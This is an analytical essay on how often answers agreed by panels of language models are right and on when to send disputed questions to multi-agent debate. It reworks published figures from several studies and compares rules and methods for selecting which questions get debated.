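Xiong and colleagues did not report how often agreed answers were right, but on questions with two options their figures are enough to work it out. On e-CARE, a set of 2,122 questions about causes and effects, ChatGPT was right on 81.53%, Davinci-003 on 79.69%, and both on 71.96%. Exactly one was right on 81.53 + 79.69 − 2 × 71.96 = 17.3% of the questions, which were the disputed ones. Both were wrong on the remaining 10.7%, and with two options they must have chosen the same answer. So 71.96 of every 82.7 agreed answers were right, or 87%. The same arithmetic gives the figures for other pairs and sets:

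| Models and question set | Better model alone | Disputed | Agreed answers right | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003, COPA | 96.8% | 4.4% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003, e-CARE | 81.5% | 17.3% | 87.0% | 94.5% |
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003, StrategyQA | 71.5% | 24.6% | 77.1% | 85.0% |
| Two versions of ChatGPT, e-CARE | 81.5% | 4.0% | 82.8% | 95.1% |
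| ChatGPT and GPT-4, PIQA | 95.2% | 18.0% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| LLaMA and Vicuna, StrategyQA | 63.1% | 35.7% | 64.3% | 67.9% |

COPA also asks about causes and effects, but its questions are easier. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer.

In every row, the answers two models agreed on were right more often than the better model's answers, but the gain was always smaller than it would have been with independent errors. On e-CARE, agreement between ChatGPT and Davinci-003 added 5.5 points, while independent errors would have added 13. Their error correlation was about 0.45, close to the 0.5 in the worked example. The correlation between the two versions of ChatGPT was about 0.87, and their agreed answers were hardly more accurate than one version's answers. Accepting GPT-4's answers only when ChatGPT agreed added only about one point and left 18% of the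 questions disputed. Agreement between LLaMA and Vicuna, two small open-weight models, also added about one point, and more than a third of their agreed answers were wrong.

These calculations assume that every reply named one of the options. If Xiong and colleagues counted some unreadable replies as wrong, a few of the joint errors were not agreements, and agreed answers were right slightly more often than calculated. On sets with more than two options, the published numbers give only a lower limit on how often agreed answers were right, because two wrong models may have chosen different options. On CSQA, which has five options, at least 83.6% of the answers that ChatGPT and Davinci-003 agreed on were right. Because the models are so old, the table is more useful for the size of the gap between real and independent errors than for the accuracies.

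### Newer panels of different models

The most recent figures for leading models from different companies come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, in which GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. The paper gives their average accuracy, their error correlation and the accuracy of their majority vote. Together these determine, to within a point or so, how often all three gave the same verdict and how often that verdict was right:

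| | RewardBench (400 pairs) | PKU-SafeRLHF (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one model | 92% | 71% |
| Error correlation | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Disputed | about 10% | about 25% |
| Agreed answers right | about 96% | about 80% |
| Expected with independent errors | 99.9% | 94% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences between responses built for safety training, all three models, each from a different company, gave the same verdict and contradicted the answer key on about 15% of the pairs, or one in five of the pairs they agreed on. Some of those verdicts may be defensible, because the key records preferences, not facts. There appears to be no published test yet of how often the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, are right when they agree with models from other companies.

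A larger panel doesn't guarantee better results. All nine of Kohli's models agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 91%. On the other 29, they all chose the same wrong label from three options. All nine were wrong on 51 of the full 1,000 pairs, sometimes with different wrong labels, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

Liu's panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each answering once:

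| Question set | Majority answer right, all questions | Unanimous | Unanimous answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad mathematics | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |

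Agreement was most reliable in mathematics, where the models wrote their own answers. On OlympiadBench the panel agreed on about half the problems, and its unanimous answers were 19 points more accurate than its majority answers overall.

The last two rows may be less reliable. Chen measured an accuracy of 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone on a sample of MMLU-Pro, so a panel that includes it should score far above 46%. Liu's program may have misread many of the panel's answers. Liu also describes GPQA as a multiple-choice test, but the six GPQA questions on which the panel's unanimous answer was marked wrong had written answers. Two of the panel's six answers were correct, but the grading program did not recognize their form. Counting them as right raises the accuracy of unanimous GPQA answers from 77% to 85%.

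The four genuine errors on GPQA show how separately trained models make the same mistake. In one, every model gave the energy of a chemical reaction as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, using the usual textbook unit, but the key gave the same quantity per gram. In another, all four models attributed an absorption line in a distant object's spectrum to the line's best-known source, which was not the answer in the key. The models agreed because they followed the same convention or rule of thumb, whereas a slip in arithmetic would have produced different numbers.

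### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* provides evidence on agreement among many models of unequal ability. Fifteen models from 12 organizations answered 305 four-option questions that legal experts had checked. The models answered from memory, without internet access, at temperature zero. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and the weakest, Command R, got 57.7%.

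All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so at least 95% of their agreed answers were right, even if they chose the same wrong option on each of those 5. But they disagreed on more than two thirds of the questions. A panel this large agrees mostly on questions that even its weakest members can answer, and a user could have relied on Gemini alone for those.

Smaller panels are riskier because failing models chose the same wrong option at a rate of 87%. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the two most accurate models, choose the same wrong option at that rate when both are wrong. If their errors were otherwise independent, 98.6% of their agreed answers would be right. If Claude missed every question that Gemini missed, the figure would be 91.3%. The benchmark does not report how often this pair failed together, so the true value could be anywhere between the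 two.

The majority vote was less accurate than Gemini alone because the models so often gave the same wrong answer. A procedure that sends every disagreement to debate would at least include the questions that only a minority of models answered correctly.

Some of the shared errors came from faults in the test. Of the five questions that no model got right, one depended on a resolution missing from the prompt, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. For the other two, the correct answer was a "both" or "none" option, and models tended to choose a concrete option instead. A sixth question, which only one model got right, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". False agreement can therefore be a sign of a badly written question as well as a gap in the models' knowledge.

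### When one model agrees with itself

Ding mainly studied repeated samples from the same model. Fifty-three people on a graduate computing course asked three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 questions from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They drew 50 samples each time, 265,000 in total. For each question, Ding compared the share of samples that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right.

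The rank correlation between the two was always positive but never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation. For each model it was higher on AIME than on GPQA, probably because AIME has a thousand possible answers, so guesses rarely match.

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, but 48% of these high-agreement answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong on 52% of all the questions, so selecting those with high agreement lowered the error rate by only four percentage points. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. When it reasoned in writing before answering, the error rate of its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%, although it reached high agreement just as often. The models also repeated many errors across different people's prompts. On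 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave a consistent wrong answer to everyone who asked. Ding notes that the answer key may be wrong for a few of these questions.

Ding also ran a small check across developers, taking 10 samples from each of three Claude models and comparing each model's most common answers with GPT-4.1's on 46 GPQA questions. The Claude models' agreement with GPT-4.1 ranged from 48% to 63%.

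| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected from each model's habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 questions | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 questions | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 questions | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The last column accounts for the models sharing a tendency to pick certain letters, which would make wrong answers match. With so few questions, the difference for Opus could be due to chance, but that is less likely for Haiku and Sonnet. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model agreed, their answer was wrong between about a fifth and just under half of the time. These rates are specific to hard questions and to models with modest scores on them, and GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model.

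More recent models also repeat their mistakes. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) describes a test in which models answered 1,700 questions eight times each, with the options presented differently each time. GPT-6.1-sol chose the same option every time on 80.9% of the questions, and 78.5% of those answers were right. It gave the same wrong answer eight times on about 17% of all questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and a DeepSeek model were unanimous less often, and 79% to 81% of their unanimous answers were right. A preference for one letter or position cannot easily explain these errors, because the presentation changed.

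Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples of one model and 0.47 between models from different developers, which favours using a panel of different models. On the 2024 AIME problems, the majority answer of a mixed panel was also 13 to 17 points more accurate than that of repeated samples from one model. But the degree of agreement was a better guide to whether the majority answer was right when the samples came from one model. There were only 30 problems, so the result is tentative. It suggests that a mixed panel can find more right answers but show less clearly which ones to trust.

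### Very easy and very hard questions

Agreement improves accuracy most on questions of middling difficulty. The formula for two models shows this if the correlation stays at 0.5, there are four options, and the models choose the same wrong one in 60% of joint errors:

| Accuracy of each model | Disputed | Agreed answers right | Gain over one model | Same wrong answer, as a share of all questions |
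|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6% | 98% | 3 points | 2% |
| 80% | 21% | 91% | 11 points | 7% |
| 60% | 35% | 74% | 14 points | 17% |
| 40% | 43% | 49% | 9 points | 29% |
| 25% | 45% | 28% | 3 points | 39% |

On very easy question sets, there are few errors to catch. The gain is even smaller than the table shows if the remaining errors are mostly ones that the models share, such as those caused by faulty questions or widespread misconceptions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports an example with a single model, GPT-5, which answered 77 questions from the American law school admission test five times each. It got 75 questions right. Its five answers agreed on 75 questions, including the two it got wrong, so 73 of its 75 unanimous answers were right, which is no better than its accuracy on the whole test.

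Sampling several answers can sometimes correct errors on easy questions. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, taking the most common of five answers corrected 18 of GPT-5's roughly 28 mistakes. The samples had disagreed on those 18 questions. Correcting them raised accuracy by less than two points because GPT-5 had started at 97.3%.

On very hard question sets, models agree on wrong answers more often than on right ones. A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time, and so are two such models when they agree. Accuracy can fall below 25% if a wrong option looks more convincing than the right one, and agreement is then evidence against the answer. If two models are each right on only 15% of such questions, their agreed answers are right less than 9% of the time, even if their errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options. Repeated samples from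 one model can also agree on wrong answers more often than on right ones. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that on MedXpertQA, a very hard medical test, 79% of the answers that eight samples of one model agreed on were wrong.

A user who sees only the votes may not notice that a set of questions is too hard for the models. In the table, the share of questions that are disputed barely changes as accuracy falls from 40% to 25%, while the share of agreed answers that are right drops from about half to little more than a quarter.

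## Deciding which questions go to debate

Once a panel has answered, the user needs a rule for whether to accept the most popular answer or hold a debate. The strictest rule sends a question to debate whenever any two answers differ. A more lenient rule sends it only if the most popular answer's share of the votes falls below a set level, such as 75%. The most lenient rule sends it only if no answer has more than half of the votes.

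The table applies these rules to the worked example of the previous section, in which the models are 80% accurate and share many of their mistakes. It gives the escalation rate for panels of different sizes:

| Panel | Any disagreement | Majority share below 75% | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 models | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 3 models | 29% | 29% | 4% |
| 5 models | 37% | 20% | 5% |
| 9 models | 45% | 23% | 6% |

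With two models, the rules are identical because any disagreement leaves no majority. Under the strictest rule, the escalation rate keeps rising as the panel grows. Under the 75% threshold, the rate has no steady trend because votes come in whole numbers, so the threshold requires three votes out of three, four out of five, or seven out of nine. The most lenient rule escalates few questions in any of the larger panels. It never escalates a two-option question when the panel has an odd number of members, because one option always has a majority.

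The drawback of a lenient rule is that the user accepts answers the models disagree on. Three of these models would split two to one on about 25% of questions, and the majority would be right on only 59% of those, compared with 95% of the questions on which all three agree. Accepting the majority answer on those split questions makes sense only if debate would not improve on 59% by enough to be worth running.

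Published systems mostly use the strictest rule. In HCP-MAD (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model each answer every question and debate only if they disagree. If the debate ends without agreement, additional models vote. The system answered 54% of GPQA questions correctly, compared with 49% for the Llama model alone and 43% for the Qwen model alone.

Niu and Zhang (2026), in *ARMOR-MAD*, used three different models (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus) on 200 questions from each of four sets. They set the threshold at a majority share of 0.67, which they describe as accepting any answer with two of the three votes. But two thirds is slightly less than 0.67, so a program that applied the number literally would send two-to-one splits to debate. The results suggest that this happened. On MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, voting alone would have been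 right on about 64% of the questions that went to debate, which is hard to explain if all three answers had been different. The figures therefore probably describe the strictest rule:

| Question set | Escalation rate | Accepted answers right | Accuracy, voting only | Accuracy, every question debated | Accuracy, selected questions debated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 10.5% | 99.4% | 93.0% | 89.0% | 96.5% |
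| MMLU, exam questions | 25.0% | 95.3% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 90.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, harder exam questions | 59.5% | 96.3% | 71.5% | 76.0% | 81.5% |
| MATH, hardest level | 83.0% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 63.5% | 65.5% |

On GSM8K and MMLU, debating every question gave worse results than voting. Selecting which questions to debate can therefore keep debate from overturning right answers, as well as save computation. The selective system also stopped its debates early and weighted the final answers differently, so selection does not account for the whole improvement. A difference of 2.5 points on 200 questions is five answers.

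### Comparing the gain with the cost

In principle, a question should go to debate when the expected gain in accuracy is greater than the cost. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved a rule of this kind for a related problem, in which a cheap classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) can pass an input to a more expensive one. With debate in place of the second classifier, the rule is:

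escalate if (chance of being right after debate) − (chance of being right now) > cost

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and debate would raise that to 75%. This would cut the risk of error from 40% to 25%, but the debate would take extra time and computation. Sending the question to debate is better when the 15-point reduction is worth more than those resources.

To compare cost with accuracy, the user has to put a dollar value on a right answer. The six-turn debate in the earlier price example cost about 14 cents. If a right answer is worth $1 more than a wrong one, a debate has to raise accuracy by more than 14 percentage points to be worthwhile. If it is worth $10 more, the threshold falls to 1.4 points. The same votes can therefore justify a debate in one application but not in another. HCP-MAD defines the same trade-off, accuracy minus a multiple of the token cost,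 but uses it to describe how to judge a system, not to select questions.

The rule depends on how likely the current answer is to be right and how likely the answer after debate would be to be right. Uncertainty about the current answer reflects only the first probability. Suppose the leading answers to two questions each have a 50% chance of being right. On the first question, a model has made a calculation error that another can point out, so debate would raise the chance to 85%. The second question is about an obscure date that none of the models knows, so debate would leave the chance at 50%. Only the first question is worth debating, though the votes on both may look the same.

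Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out when confidence in the first answer is nevertheless a sufficient guide. It works as well as the best rule if ranking questions by that confidence puts them in the same order as ranking them by the expected gain. This happens, for example, if the second step is equally reliable on every question. They also identify three situations in which confidence can fail:

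- The second step is a specialist. A debate may settle mathematical disagreements well and do nothing for historical ones, so the least certain questions need not be the ones it can help with.
- The answer key contains errors. An ambiguous or wrongly marked question makes models look uncertain, but no amount of debate will reliably produce the expected answer.
- The questions change. A confidence level that meant 90% accuracy in the trial may mean 70% on a new subject.

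In these situations, Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small model on labelled examples to predict the gain, and its predictions led to better choices than confidence did. They also show that a wrong decision loses only the difference between gain and cost, so mistakes matter little on borderline questions, where the two are nearly equal.

For debate, it helps to split the gain into corrections and *backfires*, debates that turn a right answer into a wrong one. If p is the chance that the current answer is right, f the chance that debate corrects a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one, then:

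gain = (1 − p) × f − p × b

Uncertainty is a poor guide to which questions to debate when f and b vary from question to question. If f and b were the same for all questions, the gain would fall steadily as p rose, and the least certain questions would always be the best to debate.

### How well votes predict a useful debate

In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) measured corrections and backfires separately for unanimous and divided votes. The votes on each question were three samples from the same model rather than answers from different models. They tested two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, on 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several supplied passages. The models answered in their own words, and an answer counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference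 answer.

For each question, the model gave three independent answers at a temperature of 0.7, and the program took the majority answer. Separately, two copies of the same model debated for three rounds and a moderator gave a verdict. Hu and colleagues allowed each method to generate at most 960 tokens per question, but the debates used far more of this allowance than the votes. Because they ran a debate on every question, they could count what it would have changed in each group. The results for Llama were:

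| Three first answers | Questions | Right by vote | Debate helped | Debate backfired | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 127 | 52% | 17 | 18 | −1 |
| Split two to one | 99 | 43% | 14 | 17 | −3 |
| All different | 74 | 16% | 16 | 2 | +14 |

Debate improved accuracy only when all three answers differed. Hu and colleagues conclude that high vote entropy identifies questions that are safe to debate, because only 2 of 74 debates backfired. They also conclude that it does not identify the questions that need a debate, because helpful debates occurred in every group.

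The first half of that conclusion needs qualifying. When all three answers differed, the vote had produced only about 12 right answers, so debate could turn few right answers wrong. It did so for 2 of the 12, or 17%, compared with 27% of the right answers after unanimous votes and 40% after two-to-one splits. With Ministral, debate turned 9 of about 18 right answers wrong when all three differed, a higher rate than in either of the other groups. Debating these questions still corrected more answers than it made wrong, because so many were wrong to begin with.

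Corrections were more regular, with Llama's debates correcting 25% to 28% of the wrong answers in each group. Over all 300 questions, they corrected 26% of wrong answers and spoiled 31% of right ones. At those rates, the formula gives a positive gain only where fewer than about 46% of the current answers are right, even if debate costs nothing. The share of right answers was well below that level on questions with three different answers, but not reliably below it on questions with a two-to-one split.

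Hu and colleagues state in their abstract that 66% of the helpful debates followed votes that were unanimous but wrong. In their detailed results, the figure is 36% (17 of 47). The 66% (31 of 47) also includes debates that followed two-to-one splits. In this experiment, a rule that never debates unanimous answers therefore gives up about a third of the possible corrections and avoids 18 backfires.

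The counts for each group make it possible to compare the escalation rules directly:

| Questions sent to debate | Llama: escalation rate | Llama: accuracy | Ministral: escalation rate | Ministral: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 40.3% | 0% | 49.0% |
| All three answers different | 25% | 45.0% | 31% | 50.7% |
| Any disagreement | 58% | 44.0% | 67% | 48.0% |
| All | 100% | 43.7% | 100% | 47.0% |

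The most lenient rule did best with both models, but by very little. For Llama, it beat always debating by 1.3 percentage points, or four questions, and the true difference could plausibly lie between −3.7 and +5.3 points. For Ministral, it beat always voting by 1.7 points, with a range of −1.7 to +4.0. Neither result is statistically significant, and neither is the combined result for the two models. The evidence that the rule beats voting is stronger for Llama, whose 16 corrections against 2 backfires are unlikely to be due to chance, while Ministral's 14 against 9 could easily be.

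A perfect selector, which used whichever of the vote or the debate was right, would have reached 56% accuracy with Llama and 58% with Ministral. The entropy rule achieved 11% and 19% of the possible improvement over the better fixed method. Some of the rest may be impossible for any rule to achieve, because both methods involve random sampling and one will sometimes be right by chance.

Hu and colleagues also trained two statistical models to select questions, using the votes and the lengths of the question and its passages. Neither beat the simple entropy rule, but 300 questions are too few to train such a model well. In a separate test, they looked for mistakes among the unanimous answers by asking Llama to give one reason why its answer might be wrong and then change or keep it. Llama proposed a change in all 127 cases, although 66 of the answers were right, so its responses were useless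 for selecting questions. The prompt may have caused this by requiring an objection before the decision.

These are small models, and each debate was between copies of the same model. On GSM8K, always debating instead of voting reduced Llama's accuracy from 83% to 61%. A rule that works on one kind of question can therefore lower accuracy on another.

### Starting from one model's confidence

Voting rules need answers from the whole panel before they can decide whether a question needs debate. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) introduced DOWN, a method that starts with a single model's answer. DOWN measures confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens in its response, or uses the confidence the model states in words if those probabilities aren't available. If confidence is above a threshold, DOWN returns the answer. Otherwise, two more agents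 answer, and all three revise their answers after reading each other's responses and confidence scores.

Eo and colleagues chose the threshold from 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 using a formula that rewards accuracy and skipped debates. Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers. On 756 questions about short stories such as murder mysteries, three copies of GPT-4o mini scored 57.1% with DOWN and 57.3% when they debated every question. One copy alone scored 55.8%. DOWN averaged 1.8 model calls per question. An accepted answer takes one call and a debated question takes six, so DOWN debated about 16% of the questions.

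Not all of the reported improvement can come from debate. With Llama 3.3 70B, DOWN averaged 1.02 calls per question, or about three debates in the whole set, yet it got about 11 more questions right than the single model. Three debates can correct at most three answers, so something else must have contributed, perhaps a different prompt for the first answer. On another test with a smaller Llama model, DOWN beat both a single answer and debating every question by 0.44 points, which is one question out of 229.

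Eo and colleagues also ran DOWN with three different models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-2.5 72B and GPT-4o mini), choosing at random which one answered first. DOWN again needed far fewer calls than debating every question. But on StrategyQA, only 53% of the changes it made to first answers were corrections, compared with 69% when the models debated every question. With copies of a single model, DOWN had the higher share of corrections.

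Averaging token probabilities over a whole response can hide the uncertainty that matters. If a response has 299 tokens with a probability of 0.95 and one crucial token with a probability of 0.40, the average is still 0.948. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) presents LASE, a system that checks only the tokens of the final answer and uses the least certain of them. It sends the question to debate if the lowest probability is below a threshold, or if the model spreads its probabilities too widely over the possible next tokens.

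LASE escalates in stages. One agent criticizes the lead model's answer, and the lead model revises it. If the revised answer fails the confidence test, another agent offers support, and an expert agent can follow. The process stops as soon as the lead model's answer passes the test. The helper agents differ in their prompts and temperatures, so LASE does not test whether different models disagree.

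On MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone and 87.2% with LASE, while its average token use rose from about 700 to 1,100. A majority vote of seven samples scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and a full debate scored 74.8% with 11,800. GPT-4.1 mini improved much less with LASE, from 73.0% to 74.2%.

Yoa and colleagues derive a minimum for the gain from this kind of selection:

gain ≥ (share of questions escalated) × (chance that a helper contributes a right answer) × (resulting increase in the lead model's accuracy)

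If LASE sends 20% of questions to debate, a helper contributes a right answer to half of those, and that raises the lead model's accuracy on them by 30 points, then overall accuracy rises by at least 3 points. This assumes that the other debates do no harm on average. That is doubtful because debates can backfire, so users should test the assumption on their own questions.

Answers that scored higher on LASE's confidence measure were more often right. On MATH-500, 85.5% of answers were right when every token had a probability of at least 0.99, compared with 50.9% when at least one token fell below 0.50. However, LASE would accept the most confident answers without a check, and about one in seven of those was wrong. When a model reasons before answering, a mistake in the reasoning can also make a wrong final answer look almost certain.

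### Reading a self-critique

A model's wording may contain information that its confidence score does not. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) had one model answer a question, argue for a plausible alternative, and give a confidence score for each side. Their program then extracted 41 features from the text, including hedging words, readability and the type of question. A small neural network used these features to decide whether to hold a debate.

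Fan and colleagues trained the network on labelled questions from two sets and tested it on six others without adjusting it. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a single answer was right 76.6% of the time and used 653 tokens. Debating every question raised accuracy to 81.9% but used 4,034 tokens. iMAD reached 82.0% with 1,300 tokens. DOWN, with a fixed threshold of 0.8 instead of one tuned for the task, reached 79.2% with 1,161 tokens.

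Fan and colleagues also recorded what a debate would have done to the questions that iMAD did not escalate. As shares of all MedQA questions, the outcomes were:

| Effect of debate | Escalated | Not escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a wrong answer | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Spoils a right answer | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| Right answer stays right | 3.7% | 66.3% |
| Wrong answer stays wrong | 1.0% | 10.5% |

iMAD escalated 60% of the errors that debate could correct and only 9% of those it could not. This is close to what the expected-gain rule demands, and it is surprising because the training labels recorded only whether the first answer was right. They did not record whether debate would improve it. The network somehow learned more than its labels directly taught, and it would be worth checking whether this holds for other models and forms of debate.

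Llama's self-critique may have been useless, unlike iMAD's, because of the information each program used. Hu and colleagues used only the model's final decision to change or keep its answer, whereas iMAD used many details of the text. The models also differed greatly in ability. On MedQA, debate corrected about half of the wrong answers and made about 9% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, debate would raise accuracy on any group of questions where fewer than about 85% of first answers are right. The equivalent threshold for Llama on MuSiQue was 46%. The right threshold therefore depends on how good the debates are, so a user cannot simply copy it from another system.

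### Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

Two models can choose the same option for incompatible reasons, and *SELENE* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats this as grounds for debate. Several agents each give an answer, their reasoning and a confidence score. Another program turns each agent's reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and SELENE measures the average distance between these lists. It also compares each agent's stated confidence with a score based on the probability the model gave to its answer. SELENE starts a debate if either the distance or the mismatch in confidence is too large.

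Verma and colleagues tuned both thresholds on a small validation set. In their main tests, every agent was a copy of GPT-4 Turbo, so the differences in reasoning came from one model. The token costs below are multiples of the cost of a single answer:

| Question set | Debates skipped | Token cost with selection | Token cost when debating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no reading questions | 58% | 1.4 | 3.7 |
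| CosmosQA, everyday situations | 43% | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Amazon's internal product questions | 27% | 2.1 | 3.9 |

SELENE cut computation by more than half on the two public sets and by slightly less than half on the internal one. But the questions it settled without debate do not seem to have been especially easy. On BoolQ, the answers it accepted without debate were right 82.1% of the time, while the whole system, which includes a more elaborate method of judging debates, scored 84.9%. If both figures come from the same set of questions, the debated answers were right about 89% of the time.

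The confidence check may be part of the reason. It detects a mismatch between two measures of confidence, not low confidence, so if all the agents reason alike and correctly report that they are unsure, SELENE skips the debate. The published formula also converts a probability p into p / (1 + p), which can never exceed 0.5. An agent that is certain of its answer and says so would therefore show a mismatch of 0.5, although the two measures should match. Comparing stated confidence with p itself would avoid this problem.

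### Asking another model without a debate

A model's inconsistency can also be a reason to ask a different model. *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSwitch, a method in which the strongest model first answers a question several times. If all its answers are the same, the user accepts that answer. If not, the next model answers the same number of times without reading the first model's arguments, and a weighted vote over all the samples decides the answer. Models get more weight for being more consistent and for having a better record.

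With two models and an even split of the samples, stopping early gives the same result as a simple vote over all the samples. Suppose each model may answer eight times and the first gives (A) every time. Even if the second answered (B) eight times, the vote would be a tie, and a tie-break in favour of the first model would select (A), so the second model's answers cannot change the outcome. If the first model makes the same mistake every time, ModelSwitch accepts it.

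Chen and colleagues tested ModelSwitch with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on six question sets, allowing up to 16 samples per question. It used 34% fewer on average. It needed 9.2 samples per question on GSM8K and 13.4 on MMLU-Pro, which means it queried the second model on about 15% of GSM8K questions and 68% of MMLU-Pro questions.

In a comparison with debate systems, ModelSwitch used three different models and a limit of 15 samples. It scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, against 53% for one answer from the best single model and 44% for a debate between different models. Collecting more votes worked better than debate in this test, though these models are old.

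### What each method requires

The choice often depends on what the user has available. Several methods need token probabilities, and some need questions with known answers.

| Method | Models needed for the decision | Questions with known answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting rules | Several, or repeated samples of one | Not required, but useful for choosing the rule | No |
| DOWN | One | Needed to tune the threshold | Yes, or stated confidence |
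| LASE | One | Useful for setting the thresholds | Yes |
| iMAD | One | Needed to train the classifier | No |
| SELENE | Several answers, from one model or more | Needed to tune the thresholds | Yes |
| ModelSwitch | One at first, then others | Useful for ranking and weighting the models | No |

DOWN, LASE and iMAD can accept an answer after asking only one model, so they use less computation than asking a whole panel, but no other model checks the first one's confident errors. On the hardest MATH problems, Niu and Zhang got 65.5% accuracy when they used agreement between their three models to decide which problems to debate, and 51.5% when they used the models' stated confidence. Voting alone gave 50.5%, barely less than the confidence method, so the models may have reported high confidence on most problems and rarely debated. A different confidence threshold might have narrowed the gap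 between the two methods of choosing debates.

A user with labelled questions can choose a voting rule by debating all of them once, including those on which the panel agrees. The user then counts corrections and backfires for each pattern of votes to estimate the gain from debating it. The trial has to be large because some patterns are rare. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, Llama's answers all differed on only 74 of 300 questions. The average gain from debating those 74 was 19 points, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 29. If a debate had to add 14 points to be worthwhile, 300 questions would be too few to decide whether to debate when all the answers differ.

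## Debating the disputed questions

The effect of a debate depends on its format and which models take part. The format that Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2023 for panels of different models is still worth studying, because they published enough numbers to work out what happened on the disputed questions.

### How the debate works

Each model first picks an option on its own and writes a short argument for it. If the options differ, the models debate in turns. The first model reads the question and both arguments, then either concedes or defends its choice with a new argument. If it doesn't concede, its opponent does the same after reading everything written so far. The debate ends when the models agree or after six turns, which Xiong and colleagues call rounds. The limit was four rounds for debates between two versions of ChatGPT and nine for debates among three models.

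In the prompt, Xiong and colleagues warned each model that the other's opinion was "not always true" and allowed it to revise or defend its own. The prompt ended with the question "Do you think I am more reasonable?" They showed each model the other's arguments but hid the letter the other had chosen, to keep the models from switching sides too easily.

If the models agree by the end of the debate, their common answer is the verdict. Otherwise, every argument counts as one vote for the option it supported. If two models never change their answers, each has made four arguments after six rounds, so the vote is tied and the user needs a tie-breaking rule. In a separate test, GPT-4 read the debates and gave the verdict.

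Debates between models of similar ability covered seven question sets. Five appeared in earlier sections. The other two were αNLI, where models choose which of two events explains an outcome, and Social IQa, where they answer questions about people's motives and reactions. Debates between models of unequal ability and debates among three models covered only e-CARE and PIQA.

Models of similar ability usually reached agreement. The INCON of ChatGPT and Davinci-003 fell to almost zero over six rounds. The two versions of ChatGPT stopped changing after two rounds. LLaMA and Vicuna, however, still disagreed on a noticeable share of questions at the end.

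Accuracy also rose. ChatGPT and Davinci-003 together averaged 81.6% over the seven sets, compared with 79.3% for the better of the two alone. The gain was 0.7 points for the two versions of ChatGPT and 3.3 points for LLaMA and Vicuna.

### Accuracy on disputed questions alone

Overall accuracy hides much of the effect of debate, because most questions never reached one. On sets with two options, the effect on the disputed questions is easy to isolate:

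accuracy on disputed questions = (overall accuracy after debate − share both models got right) / share disputed

On e-CARE, ChatGPT and Davinci-003 scored 83.74% after debate. They had agreed on the right answer for 71.96% of the questions, so the debates produced right answers for the other 11.78%. The models had disputed 17.30%, so 68% of the debates ended with the right answer. The table compares debate with always siding with the more accurate model:

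| Models and question set | Disputed | Right after debate | Right if siding with the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003, αNLI | 19% | 65% | 57% |
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003, e-CARE | 17% | 68% | 55% |
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003, PIQA | 21% | 78% | 59% |
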